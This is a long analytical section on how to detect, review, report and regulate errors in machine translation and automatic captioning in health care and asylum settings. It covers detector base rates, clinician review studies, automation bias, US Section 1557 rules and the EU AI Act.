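Even a good detector produces mostly false warnings when serious errors are rare. Suppose that 2% of translated sentences contain a critical error, one that could change a decision about health, liberty, rights or safety. A detector catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the sentences that have no critical error. Among 10,000 sentences, the numbers would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
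|---|---|---|---|
| Critical error | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| No critical error | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 1,140 warnings are right, or 14%. Of the sentences without a warning, 40 in 8,860 are still wrong, or about 0.45%. In general, if p is the share of sentences with a critical error, s the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of other sentences that it flags by mistake, then the share of warnings that are right is

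ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

At these rates, a leaflet of 20 sentences would get at least one warning 91% of the time, if errors and false alarms occurred independently. A patient who received several such leaflets would soon learn to ignore the warnings. But the same detector could be very useful to a bilingual reviewer. It would flag about one sentence in nine, and if the reviewer corrected every critical error in those sentences, the chance that the leaflet still contained a critical error would fall from 33% to 8%.

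When errors are common, as in the Seattle hospital's Somali translations, a larger share of warnings are right, but a larger share of sentences without warnings are wrong. If half of all sentences contained a critical error and the detector worked equally well, 89% of its warnings would be right. But 18% of the sentences without a warning would also be wrong, so users could not safely rely on a sentence just because it had no warning. Detectors may work less well in languages like Somali, since developers have fewer human ratings to train them on.

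The same calculation applies to people. With the question table, participants in the sharing experiment caught 68.7% of unsafe translations and wrongly rejected 15.2% of safe ones. If they behaved the same way when only 2% of translations were unsafe, about 8% of the translations they rejected would be unsafe, compared with about 4% without any help. Even with the table, a bilingual reviewer who received the rejected translations would get about 11 safe ones for every unsafe one.

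### Disclaimers, warnings and remedies

Many organisations could most easily meet the demand for warnings with a general disclaimer such as "This is a machine translation and may contain errors." This applies equally to every machine-translated leaflet, so it does not help a parent decide what to do about a particular one. Some readers may also be unable to act on the warning. In the museum experiment by Xiao and colleagues, visitors whose faulty translations led them to the wrong photograph were more likely to report comparing the Spanish and English texts. Those without strong Spanish could not check the translation, even though they had reason to be careful.

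A judge or a patient may learn only from a disclaimer that software produced the text, and then have a reason to ask for the original. But a disclaimer is a poor substitute for a warning about a particular passage, and it mainly protects the organisation if it comes with no way to get help.

A more useful warning would identify the doubtful passage, explain the risk and tell the user what to do next. For example, a discharge sheet translated into Somali for a child's parent could include the warning "The dose in line 4 may be wrong. Before you give the medicine, call this number and ask for a Somali interpreter." Such warnings hardly vary, so a human translator could prepare them in advance. Otherwise the parent would have to rely on a warning translated by the same software that may have got the dose wrong.

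A warning attached to one passage may lead readers to assume that everything unmarked is correct. Kuhn and colleagues cite earlier research in which marks drew people's attention towards some errors and away from others. The message about line 4 should therefore not suggest that somebody has checked the rest of the page.

The remedy also has to be one the user can carry out. Participants in the sharing experiment could choose "needs bilingual review" with no downside, and they did not have to find a reviewer. A nurse on a night shift may have nobody to ask, but could still rewrite the sentence in simpler words and translate it again, or read out the dose and have the parent show it on a syringe.

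### Sender, recipient or reviewer

Most of the translation signals suit the sender. An English-speaking doctor can read a back-translation or a table of English questions, and then reword the sentence or call an interpreter. A patient who does not know English cannot use either signal. Ki and colleagues point out that explanations for recipients would have to be in the recipients' language, and that the questions would need a different design. Neither they nor the 2023 study of physicians tested any feedback on recipients, so there is very little evidence about signals for the patients who have to act on the translations.

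This is a good reason to warn senders first, but it doesn't justify leaving recipients out. A hurried doctor can dismiss a warning, and the patient would never know about it. The patient also has information that the software lacks, such as the dose they took last month. Telling the patient which line is doubtful could prompt them to notice a change and ask about it.

In a captioned conversation, the hearing speaker is well placed to repair an error because they know what they said, but showing them the software's uncertainty may not be enough. In *Behavioral Changes in Speakers who are Automatically Captioned in Meetings*, hearing people who saw captions of their own speech marked for uncertainty spoke with a clearer voice but also faster than they did without captions, and the recogniser's error rate did not change. In *Notification Designs for Influencing Hearing Speakers' Behaviors During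 Captioned Conversations*, Seita, Andrew and Huenerfauth (2025) explore more direct prompts that ask people on a video call to speak more slowly, loudly or clearly.

Hearing people in a conversation can also correct the captions. In the *EvolveCaptions* study, six hearing participants corrected the captions of 12 deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers as they talked. The software used the corrections to choose short phrases for each speaker to record, then adapted the recogniser to that person's voice. Error rates fell for all 12 speakers within an hour, after each had recorded for about five minutes. The hearing participants didn't need a confidence score to find errors, because they could compare the captions with what they had heard. This left the correcting to the people best able to do it, although the deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers still had to make the recordings.

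The error highlights that were useless to English speakers could be the most convenient signal for a bilingual reviewer, because they point to particular words in the translation. The reviewer would also need the source beside the translation, since a highlight cannot mark something the translation left out.

A judge cannot use a confidence score that appeared on an officer's screen but was not saved. If the software stored its scores and warnings with the output, a lawyer could at least find out that a word central to the case had a low confidence score.

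## Human review and when it catches errors

Flagging a doubtful sentence helps only if somebody can check it. Hospitals that use AI scribes ask a clinician to approve every note, flagged or not. But "human review" can mean a translator comparing two texts line by line or a doctor clicking "approve" between patients. Reviewers can be expected to catch errors only if they have the source, understand both it and the output, have time to compare them, and can change or stop the output before anyone acts on it.

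| Arrangement | Has the source | Understands both sides | Has time | Can change or stop the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician signing an AI scribe's note | From memory, or a recording if one exists | Usually, but not if an interpreter was involved | Often little | Yes |
| Bilingual employee skimming a translated leaflet | Only if somebody supplies it | Uncertain | Little | Often unclear |
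| Professional editing a machine translation | Yes | Yes | Depends on the deadline | Yes |
| Interpreter on call | Yes, from the moment they join | Yes | Yes | Only after somebody calls |
| Auditor sampling past outputs | Only if somebody saved it | If chosen for the language | Yes | No, the output is already in use |

The bilingual employee is probably the weakest of these reviewers. A receptionist who gets only the Somali version of a leaflet can judge whether it reads well but not whether it is accurate. Someone who speaks Somali at home also may not be able to translate medical text, which is why US health-care rules refer to a "qualified" translator. An on-call interpreter is highly competent, but somebody has to suspect a mistake before calling, and they have little reason to suspect one when the text is fluent.

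### What doctors miss in AI drafts

A trial in a children's emergency department tested review under fairly good conditions, since the doctors could read both the record and the draft (Yesil, *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, preprint, October 2026). Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents either assembled by doctors from standard templates or drafted by a language model and reviewed by doctors. The model was open-weight, meaning anyone can download its files, and ran on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of whom had AI drafts.

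The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of 22 statements that the record did not support (82%), but caught only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the software had expanded wrongly (27%). The other 20 errors were still in the documents after a doctor had signed them. The numbers are small, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance unless most of the missed errors were repeats of the same abbreviation.

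A doctor can question a statement that nothing in the notes supports, but a wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to spot because it replaces something that was in the notes. If a doctor wrote "NAD" for "no abnormality detected" and the software expanded it to "no acute distress", the new phrase would be in the right place and sound like something a doctor would write. Bilingual reviewers may have the same trouble with mistranslated words, which can also fit their sentences.

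Raters found no seriously consequential discrepancies in the 117 final records written for doctors, and families understood their instructions about equally well with either kind of document. This is reassuring, but only 58 of the records were AI-assisted, so the true rate of serious errors in such records could still be as high as about 5%.

Counting edits would not have revealed the missed abbreviations. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, a 2025 study of 100 hospital admissions, physicians changed an average of 31.5% of each AI-written summary and 44.8% of each physician-written one. The paper presents this as a sign that the AI summaries were better. But senior physicians flagged more inaccuracies in the AI drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. The lead author,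 William Small, warned that AI can convince clinicians that its output is correct. Fewer edits can therefore mean that a draft had fewer errors or that physicians noticed fewer of them. Many edits are also unrelated to accuracy. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026) found that clinicians corrected names and doses but also turned paragraphs into lists and moved text between headings.

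NYU Langone, the New York health system where Small works, has since linked every fact in its AI summaries to its source. The links make the included facts quicker to check, but they don't point reviewers to facts the summary left out.

### Trust, fluency and workload

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing a suggested rating for each. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3%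 and 45.5%.

Reading a mammogram takes more judgement than comparing a dose in two texts, so reviewers of translations may do better than this. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 review, reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify, and that junior staff and non-specialists are more likely to accept wrong outputs. A hospital that asks whichever employee speaks the language to check translated leaflets is choosing reviewers with both disadvantages. The review also cites a simulation with 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

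Fluent writing may make automation bias worse, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which well-written summaries of fabricated research persuaded doctors to act on them. This is close to a direct test, but it is better evidence about people who must rely on a text than about reviewers who can compare it with a source.

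Institutions usually buy these tools to save time, so time for review is the condition they are most tempted to cut. In simulations that O'Kane and colleagues describe, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI scribe draft. At that pace, a doctor who sees 20 patients would need an hour and a half to edit the drafts. The heaviest users of the scribe in Hawaii spent 52.6 minutes a day on all their notes, which is enough time for fewer than 12 edits.

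Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers concluded that physicians may spend more time editing AI-drafted replies than writing their own. Instead of editing a draft carefully, a physician can discard it or skim it, and skimming is quicker.

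### Editing machine translation

Post-editing, in which professionals edit machine translations, comes closest to meeting all four conditions. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared how translators and experts in language technology edited machine translations of specialised texts.

| | Translators | Language-technology experts |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the machine translation | 358 | 353 |
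| Corrected | 194 (54%) | 255 (72%) |
| Left unchanged | 131 (37%) | 68 (19%) |
| Changed, but still wrong | 33 (9%) | 30 (8%) |
| New errors in text that had been correct | 26 | 33 |
| Errors after editing | 190 | 131 |

Editing reduced the number of errors by 47% for the translators and 63% for the experts. These counts include errors of every kind, so the editors may have caught a larger share of the dangerous ones. Still, both groups left more than a third of the errors in place, even though comparing texts is their job. The experts may have done better because they knew the subject. If so, a medical leaflet needs an editor who knows both medicine and the language.

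Translators generally think post-editing saves time. Professional editors surveyed for *QE4PE* (2025) often listed productivity and repetitive work among the strengths of machine translation, and creativity or idiom among its weaknesses. One complained that quality drops when editors are made to work faster to cut costs. These are opinions rather than measured times, but the complaint is plausible because an employer who pays less per page is paying for less checking.

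Human editing probably helps most where the software is weakest. For example, raters rarely preferred ChatGPT-4o's Armenian discharge instructions to a linguist's. But Armenian translators may also be harder to find than Spanish ones.

### The argument from mandatory sign-off

Institutions often respond to evidence of errors by pointing out that a professional must approve each output. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries*, for example, acknowledges that AI summaries sometimes contained incorrect information, and explains that clinicians will check them and remain responsible. To show that a tool is safe, the argument needs four premises:

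1. A qualified person reads every output carefully before anyone acts on it.
2. That person recognises the serious errors.
3. They correct those errors without adding new ones.
4. Whatever errors remain are rare or mild enough to accept.

A doctor's signature on a note is weak evidence that the doctor read it carefully, and Ontario's approved AI scribes were not even required to have doctors confirm that they had reviewed the note. Requiring doctors to click to confirm their review would create a record, but a hurried doctor can click without reading.

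The argument for human review is weakest on whether reviewers can recognise errors. The emergency doctors missed 16 of 22 wrong expansions in documents written in their own language about children their department had treated. An English-speaking nurse who cannot read Somali cannot recognise any errors in a Somali leaflet before signing it, however conscientious they are. A clinician working through an interpreter falls between these two cases, as the scripted visits by Rabotin and colleagues showed.

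Reviewers also introduce errors, as both groups of post-editors did. In a South Korean study of emergency discharge notes, which JUCM summarises, raters scored the language model's drafts 4.34 out of 5 for completeness and the physician-edited versions 4.23. The difference is small, and the physicians may have deliberately cut details they thought unnecessary.

A sign-off rule that is adequate in one language could be dangerous in another, because the number of errors left after review depends on how many there were to begin with. If a share p of sections contains a serious error and the reviewer fixes a share c of those, a share p(1 − c) of all sections is still faulty. At the Seattle software's rates of about 7% in Spanish and 92% in Somali, a reviewer who fixed 80% of the faulty sections would leave 1.4% of the Spanish sections faulty and 18% of the Somali ones.

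Sign-off establishes who is responsible, which helps a patient seeking an explanation or compensation, but it does not make the reviewer better at finding errors. In Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems* (2024), Danielle Bitterman, a researcher at the Boston hospital group, called human review "an essential safety step" but not a complete solution. She was concerned that providers could miss more errors as they came to rely on the software.

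### What imperfect review still achieves

Defenders of sign-off can reply that review removes many errors and that people working without AI also make them. Both claims have good support. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital. In February and March 2025, 17 doctors in the eye department prepared discharge summaries and referrals for six simulated patients. Eight edited drafts by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and nine wrote the documents themselves using templates. Specialists who were not told how each document had been written rated its overall quality from 0 to 10.

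| Document | AI draft, unedited | Doctor alone | Doctor editing an AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.0 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| Referral | 5.3 | 6.8 | 8.0 |

Edited drafts scored highest for both summaries and referrals, but in the main analysis they scored significantly higher than documents doctors wrote alone only for referrals. A single specialist rated each case and could often tell which documents doctors had written alone. The hospital had also helped develop the software. Editing a summary took about a minute less than writing one, while editing a referral took about a minute more, but either difference could be due to chance.

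The Korean physicians spent a median of 32 seconds per note when editing drafts, compared with 69.5 seconds when writing unaided, and the edited notes scored higher for correctness (4.38 against 4.20). Half a minute is not long to compare a note with a patient's record, so the good scores may be due more to the quality of the drafts than to the physicians' checking.

Work done without AI can be better than AI output, but it also contains errors. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians in the Netherlands compared 292 pairs of summaries in April 2025 without knowing whether a physician or AI had written each one. The AI summaries scored about the same as the physicians' for correctness but were less complete. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the AI ones. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted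 Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* (2026) reports that omissions in existing documentation are particularly common in intensive care, where staff have to record a great deal. Seattle's professional translators also made serious errors.

Human review is worth keeping, and in favourable cases it may justify using the tool. An AI-translated Spanish leaflet that a medical translator has edited could well be as good as one translated from scratch. But the favourable results come from doctors who could read both the record and the draft, so those results do not support having a nurse approve a translation in a language the nurse cannot read.

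### Incident reports

Some errors will get past any reviewer, so institutions also need to find them afterwards. ECRI, an American patient safety nonprofit, expanded its Problem Reporting Network in August 2026 to cover errors and near misses involving AI. The network has taken confidential reports about medical technology since 1972. ECRI's experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a hazard, they also alert manufacturers, health-care providers and regulators.

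ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision. The survey covered many kinds of AI tools, and its percentages are shares of respondents, not of AI outputs. The 35% may be the most important figure, because safety managers cannot report errors if they don't know whether they have seen any.

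Staff may also fail to report errors they notice. ECRI's *AI Use in Diagnostic Care, Rural Care Access* ranks poor recognition and reporting of harm fifth, and a culture of blame eighth, among the organisation's ten main patient safety concerns for 2026. Mandatory sign-off could discourage reporting further, since a doctor who reports a false sentence in a signed note also reports their own failure to catch it.

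### Audits by language and speaker group

An audit can find errors that nobody has noticed, provided the auditors choose outputs at random instead of waiting for complaints. Taylor and colleagues collected ratings from the same physicians who were supposed to catch the errors. Ratings from an independent auditor with the recording would be a better test. Yesil recommends comparing the software's unedited draft with the final record, which separates the errors that reviewers fixed from those they missed. This is possible only if the hospital saves the draft.

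Two auditors who check the same outputs separately can estimate how many errors they both missed. If one finds *a* errors, the other finds *b*, and *m* of these are the same, the estimated total is *ab/m*. For example, if they find 20 and 15 errors, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. The formula assumes that each auditor is equally likely to find an error whether or not the other found it. Since some errors are hard for everyone to see, the true number is probably higher.

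A random sample of all outputs can miss a high rate of serious errors in one language. If 2% of a hospital's translated leaflets are in Somali, a random audit of 200 leaflets will include about four Somali ones. Even if all four contained serious errors, they would add only two percentage points to the overall error rate. Checking 30 leaflets in each language would be more informative, because finding no serious errors in a language would make a serious error rate above about 10% unlikely for that language.

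Speech recognition needs similar audits for people with different accents or speech disabilities. These are harder to organise because a hospital may record a patient's preferred language but not how the patient speaks. The hospital could ask patients from these groups to let an auditor compare their recordings with the transcripts.

### Reports from the people affected

ECRI addresses its appeal to health-care providers and clinicians. A Somali-speaking parent who suspects a mistake would first have to convince one of them, possibly through the same translation software. A hospital could instead print a telephone number on every translated sheet, with a short explanation prepared in each language by a human translator. Deaf patients who sign would need a video line.

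A parent who cannot read the original should not have to prove that the translation is wrong. They should only need to report that the sheet gives one dose and the nurse showed them another. A reference number on the sheet would let staff find the source text, the translation and the software version, and a bilingual reviewer could then compare the texts. If the reviewer confirms the error, the hospital should also look for other families who received the same sentence.

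Asylum seekers have more to fear from complaining, because the agency that used the faulty translation may also be deciding their claim. They need a way to report the error to someone outside that agency and to correct the record before the decision.

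## What accuracy standard to require

Regulators and hospitals can set a minimum score for transcripts and translations, require them to be as good as a qualified person's, accept anything better than what users would otherwise get, or require a process such as human review. An output can meet any of these standards and still contain a critical error.

| Standard | Example | How a critical error can get through |
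|---|---|---|
| Numerical threshold | Canada requires live English television captions to score at least 98 | The few wrong words may include "not" or a dose |
| Parity with a qualified human | Researchers test whether software is "non-inferior" to professional translators | The human translations may be poor too |
| Improvement on the alternative | US health officials tolerate unreviewed machine translation in some emergencies | A dangerous tool may still beat a terrible alternative |
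| Required process | US health-care rules make a translator review important machine translations | The reviewer may miss the error |

### Machine translation in American health care

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. Youdelman and de Kervor (2025), in *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557*, explain that its regulations cover virtually every organisation in the American health system. The eCFR's *§ 92.201 Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, contains the requirements for machine translation. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation if any one of these conditions holds:

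- the text is critical to the patient's "rights, benefits, or meaningful access";
- accuracy is essential;
- the source contains "complex, non-literal or technical language".

Nearly every set of discharge instructions meets at least one condition, because drug names are technical language and doses have to be right.

The rule requires language services to be "accurate and timely", but it doesn't specify a maximum error rate for the reviewed translation, how long a review should take, or what record the translator should keep. The eCFR's *§ 92.4 Definitions* comes closest to an accuracy standard by defining a qualified translator as someone able to work "without changes, omissions, or additions". This definition describes the translator's ability, and even professional translators make serious errors.

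According to Slator, a trade publication for the language industry, an earlier, broader version of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) policy did not accept automated translation as the only tool for written documents unless a qualified translator checked the result and "edited it as needed". The present rule requires a review only under the three conditions and does not mention editing. A sensible hospital would correct the errors its reviewer found, but it would be better for the rule to require this explicitly.

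HHS's *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter to health organisations, covers two situations that the rule leaves open. In an emergency, a paramedic with no other language help may reasonably use machine translation while somebody finds an interpreter, but a qualified translator must check the output as soon as practicable. When none of the rule's three conditions for review applies, the hospital can skip the review but should warn patients that the translation may contain errors. The letter is advice and does not have the force of the regulation.

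### Spoken translation

The rules treat speech differently from writing. When a patient needs spoken language help, the hospital must offer a qualified interpreter, in person or remotely. A qualified interpreter must have proven language skills and follow interpreters' ethical principles, and an app cannot meet these requirements. Patients may decline the interpreter, but a hospital cannot offer them only an app.

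It is less clear whether the human-review requirement also applies to voice translation. The regulations define machine translation as "text-based" but "sometimes with an option for audio input or output". A chained system seems to fit this definition because it produces text along the way, but a direct speech-to-speech system may not. In their guide for the National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, Youdelman and de Kervor interpret the requirement as covering speech-based systems too, which fits the rule's purpose better than its wording.

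The question matters little in a live conversation, because nobody can review a sentence before the patient hears it. It matters more for recorded messages, such as an automated call with instructions after an operation, because a translator could check the recording before the hospital sent it.

The rule also bars hospitals from relying on staff who aren't qualified to interpret or to speak with patients directly in their language. So even at two in the morning, a hospital is supposed to provide a parent with a qualified interpreter, by telephone or video if necessary, rather than an app or a nurse who learned some Spanish at school. The regulations require the video to be free of lag, blur and irregular pauses.

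None of these language rules cover an AI scribe that writes an English note from an English conversation, because it doesn't translate anything. The human-review requirement arguably does apply if the scribe writes an English note from a Spanish conversation.

### Whether the health-care rules still apply

In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down part of the 2024 regulations in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*. HHS explained in a notice of June 1, 2026, that the decision removed protections concerning gender identity, and said it would continue to enforce the protections against discrimination based on national origin and disability. The translation requirements were still in the regulations on July 20, 2026.

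Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, another legal basis for language services, has become weaker. It bans discrimination based on race, color or national origin in federally funded programs, and HHS's Title VI regulations used to cover policies with discriminatory effects, even if nobody intended them. On July 23, 2026, HHS ended liability for such effects, although it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. A hospital that buys bad Somali translation software is probably trying to save money, not to harm Somali patients, so intent would be hard to prove. Those patients now depend more on the specific requirements under Section 1557.

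### The Justice Department's approach

The Justice Department has taken a different approach to the federal government's own services. President Trump made English the official language by executive order in March 2025. On July 14, the Justice Department's *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025) encouraged all federal agencies to consider "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation" to save money. The memo did not define responsible use or require anyone to review the output.

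The memo asked agencies to translate "mission critical" information accurately and to include a note that the English version is authoritative. Such a note can leave the reader to suffer the consequences of an error. If a translated letter gives the wrong deadline for an appeal, the agency could insist on the English deadline, which the reader could not have understood. The health-care rule is fairer because it requires the organisation that chose the software to have the translation checked.

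The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* notes that the executive order and the memo apply only to federal agencies. They do not change the duties of hospitals and other bodies that receive federal funds. But the Justice Department withdrew its guidance to those bodies, and the Department of Homeland Security rescinded its 2011 guidance. A police force that receives federal money therefore has less official advice about translation than before. Section 1557 does not replace that advice because it covers only health programs.

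The memo promised new guidance within 180 days, or by January 2026. The department issued guidance on November 12, 2026, telling agencies that they "should strive to operate solely in English", according to Political Wire's *Justice Department Tells Agencies to Move to English-Only* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump administration directs federal agencies to move to English-only, ditch foreign-language materials* (2026) says it encourages agencies to phase out multilingual materials. Williams (2026), in *DOJ Publishes Memo About English as the Official Language*, reports that the public can comment until January 11.

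If there were fewer official translations, people would probably use machine translation more, because many who receive a letter in English will put it through a phone app. No agency would have tested the app in their language, and nobody in government would know what the output said.

Congress could change this. A House bill, the *Language Access for All Act of 2026*, aims to improve access to federal services for people with limited English proficiency. According to LanguageLine, an interpreting company, the president signed the SPEAK Act in February 2026, giving HHS a year to publish guidance on including interpreters in video appointments.

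### Disability law and caption quality

The eCFR's *§ 92.202 Effective communication for individuals with disabilities* requires health organisations to take appropriate steps to make communication with disabled patients as effective as it is with others. By this standard, captions should let a deaf patient follow a doctor's explanation as well as a hearing patient could, not just better than they could without captions.

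The regulations list real-time captioning and captioned telephones among the aids a hospital can provide, but they do not distinguish human from automatic captions or set a minimum accuracy score. Automatic captions are therefore allowed, but they may not be enough in every case. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, public bodies must also give "primary consideration" to the aid a disabled person asks for. A deaf student at a state university who requests a human captioner has a strong claim, unless the university can show that another method works as well or that providing a captioner would be an undue burden.

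To test whether captions are equally effective, a university could ask deaf and hearing students the same questions after a lecture instead of relying on satisfaction ratings, which cannot show this. If the groups were otherwise similar, a large difference in their answers would be evidence that the captions were inadequate.

The duty of effective communication is still in force. In September, HHS (2026) announced an agreement with a Pennsylvania hospital over the care of a deaf patient in its emergency department. Some related rules have been delayed or may be removed. In May, HHS (2026) gave the organisations it funds another year to make their websites and apps accessible. A court settlement proposed in August would remove requirements about integrating disabled people into the community but, according to the National Health Law Program's *Statement of National Disability Organizations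 on the Department of Justice’s Proposed Resolution* (2026), would leave the other disability regulations unchanged.

Television has more specific rules. Since 2014 the US Federal Communications Commission has required captions to be accurate, synchronised with the speech, complete and properly placed on the screen, with allowances for live programmes. It set no minimum score, but in 2019 Canada's regulator set one of 98 on the NER scale for live English captions. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, used the same benchmark when it studied live subtitles between 2013 and 2015. British guidance has long recommended a delay of no more than three seconds. The delays in the American broadcast captions in the 2026 viewer study were much longer.

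In the original version of NER, the score is

NER = 100 × (N − E − R) / N

where N is the number of words in the captions, E is the total penalty for content lost in editing and R is the total penalty for misrecognised words. A minor error costs 0.25 points, a standard error 0.5 and a serious error, such as a believable false statement, 1. At 150 words a minute, a score of 98 allows three penalty points a minute. A half-hour news programme could therefore contain 90 serious errors and still pass.

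Broadcasters would be unhappy with that programme, and in practice most penalties come from smaller errors. The score is useful for comparing captioning companies, but it would be a poor standard for an evacuation order, where viewers need every road and place name to be right.

### Translation under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include some that help officials examine asylum applications or assess evidence. Developers of these systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, state it in the instructions and make human oversight possible. The Act does not specify what level is appropriate for each use.

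These duties may not apply to translation software, even in asylum cases. Article 6 exempts systems that perform only a preparatory task, and the Act's introductory recitals give the translation of initial documents as an example. The reason given there is that preparatory work has very little influence on the later assessment.

That reasoning is sound when a caseworker is sorting a large file and needs to know which documents are birth certificates, but wrong when applied to a claimant's own account. In the case of the Afghan woman whose "I" became "we", the judge relied on the translation to decide whether she was honest. The recitals are not binding, so a court could still treat the translation of a personal statement as more than preparatory. Ordinary translation of hospital leaflets isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

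### Is it better than nothing?

People who support using unreviewed machine translation often argue that it is better than nothing. The full argument goes roughly like this:

1. Without the software, users would get no translation.
2. The output does them more good than harm on balance.
3. They do not trust it more than it deserves.
4. Using it does not displace a better service.
5. So institutions should provide it without waiting for human review.

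Evidence supports the claim that many people would get no translation. In the study that Wu and colleagues cite, only 8% of patients got discharge instructions in their preferred language. About 28.5 million people in the United States had limited English proficiency in 2024, according to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026), and about half of the adults among them report having faced a language barrier in health care.

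But the 8% figure describes what hospitals did, which may be less than they could have done. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (2026) found that staff often fail to use the language tools they have, although interpreters for less common languages can also be hard to find. If staff could have reached an interpreter by phone, that interpreter was the alternative to the software, even if nobody called. A hospital that relies on this argument should record whether staff tried to reach an interpreter and how long the wait would have been.

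Whether the output does more good than harm depends on the language and the task. Suppose a correct instruction brings a benefit b, compared with no translation, and a seriously wrong one causes a harm h. If a share q of instructions is seriously wrong, the software helps on average when (1 − q)b is greater than qh, which means

q < b / (b + h)

If a wrong instruction does as much harm as a correct one does good, the software does more good than harm as long as fewer than half are wrong. If a wrong instruction does four times as much harm, the limit falls to 20%. In the Seattle software's translations of instructions from 2023 and 2024, 7% of Spanish sections, 41% of Vietnamese sections and 92% of Somali sections had errors that could affect care. The Spanish translations would meet both limits, the Vietnamese only the looser one, and the Somali neither.

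This is a rough guide, because many of those errors might only have delayed care and researchers have not measured b or h for these patients. Newer software may also do better. Still, the calculation shows why the argument can hold for Spanish but not for Somali at the same hospital, even though Somali families may have fewer alternatives.

The claim about trust is the weakest part of the argument. Without help, English speakers in the COVID-19 experiment approved about half of the unsafe Spanish translations. Patients reading a fluent leaflet in their own language have even less reason to suspect an error. A family that receives English instructions knows it cannot read them and may ask a nurse or a neighbour for help. A family that receives a fluent translation doesn't have that reason to ask, so a wrong translation can leave it worse off than no translation.

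There is also a realistic risk that machine translation will replace interpreters. The Justice Department's press release about the 2025 memo described an effort to "minimize non-essential multilingual services", and the memo suggested spending any savings on English education. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights lists overreliance on machine translation among the recurring problems it found. A hospital could check for this by comparing how often staff call interpreters before and after it introduces an app. If calls fall while the number of patients who need language help stays the same, the app is replacing interpreters.

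The argument is strongest in the emergency that HHS describes. The paramedic has no other help, delay could be dangerous, somebody is already looking for an interpreter, and a translator will check the output later. It is a much weaker reason for a hospital to hand out unreviewed Somali instructions every day for years.

A serious objection to requiring review, however, is that it can make patients less safe. If a translator needs two days to check a leaflet, a Spanish-speaking family may go home with an English one. Hospitals can avoid much of this delay by having common instructions translated in advance. For other instructions, the best compromise may be to provide the machine translation immediately in languages where tests have found few serious errors, then have a translator check it the next day and phone the family about any mistake. The HHS letter allows delayed checking only in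 urgent circumstances, so regulators would have to decide whether an ordinary evening discharge qualifies.

### Standards that depend on the risk

Requiring the same evidence for every use would be wasteful. *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine* proposes randomised trials for software that makes treatment recommendations, and lighter methods such as usability tests for administrative work and general health education. The article is about software that talks with patients, but the same approach makes sense for translation, because a mistranslated dose can do more harm than an awkwardly translated greeting.

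Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, goes further and argues that good average performance should not make up for a critical failure. Under this proposal, evaluators would first define the system's intended use and the failures that clinicians consider critical. They would then test whether the software recognises medically important speech, preserves its meaning, gives advice that fits local care, detects danger and can pass the patient to a human. They would also check whether patients understand what they hear and can act on it, and who oversees the system.

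Hussein calls the pass marks "non-compensatory safety gates". In an ordinary scoring system, a product gets a weighted total, such as

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where each s is a score on one measure and each w is its weight. A high score for price or convenience can then outweigh a low one for accuracy. Ontario's selection of AI scribes, with no minimum score for accuracy, was an extreme case. With gates, a product must pass each essential test separately. Hussein's hypothetical example is a Somali-speaking patient recovering from an operation. If the software misses a sign of danger, that failure could block its use even if it did well on average.

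Hussein acknowledges that the proposal is untested, and it deliberately sets no universal numbers. Without them, a developer who wants to pass the gate has a reason to test less. Software that makes a critical error in 0.5% of translations has a 90% chance of getting through 20 test translations without one, but only a 5% chance of getting through 600. Regulators should therefore set the test size and the highest acceptable error rate together, and separately for each language.

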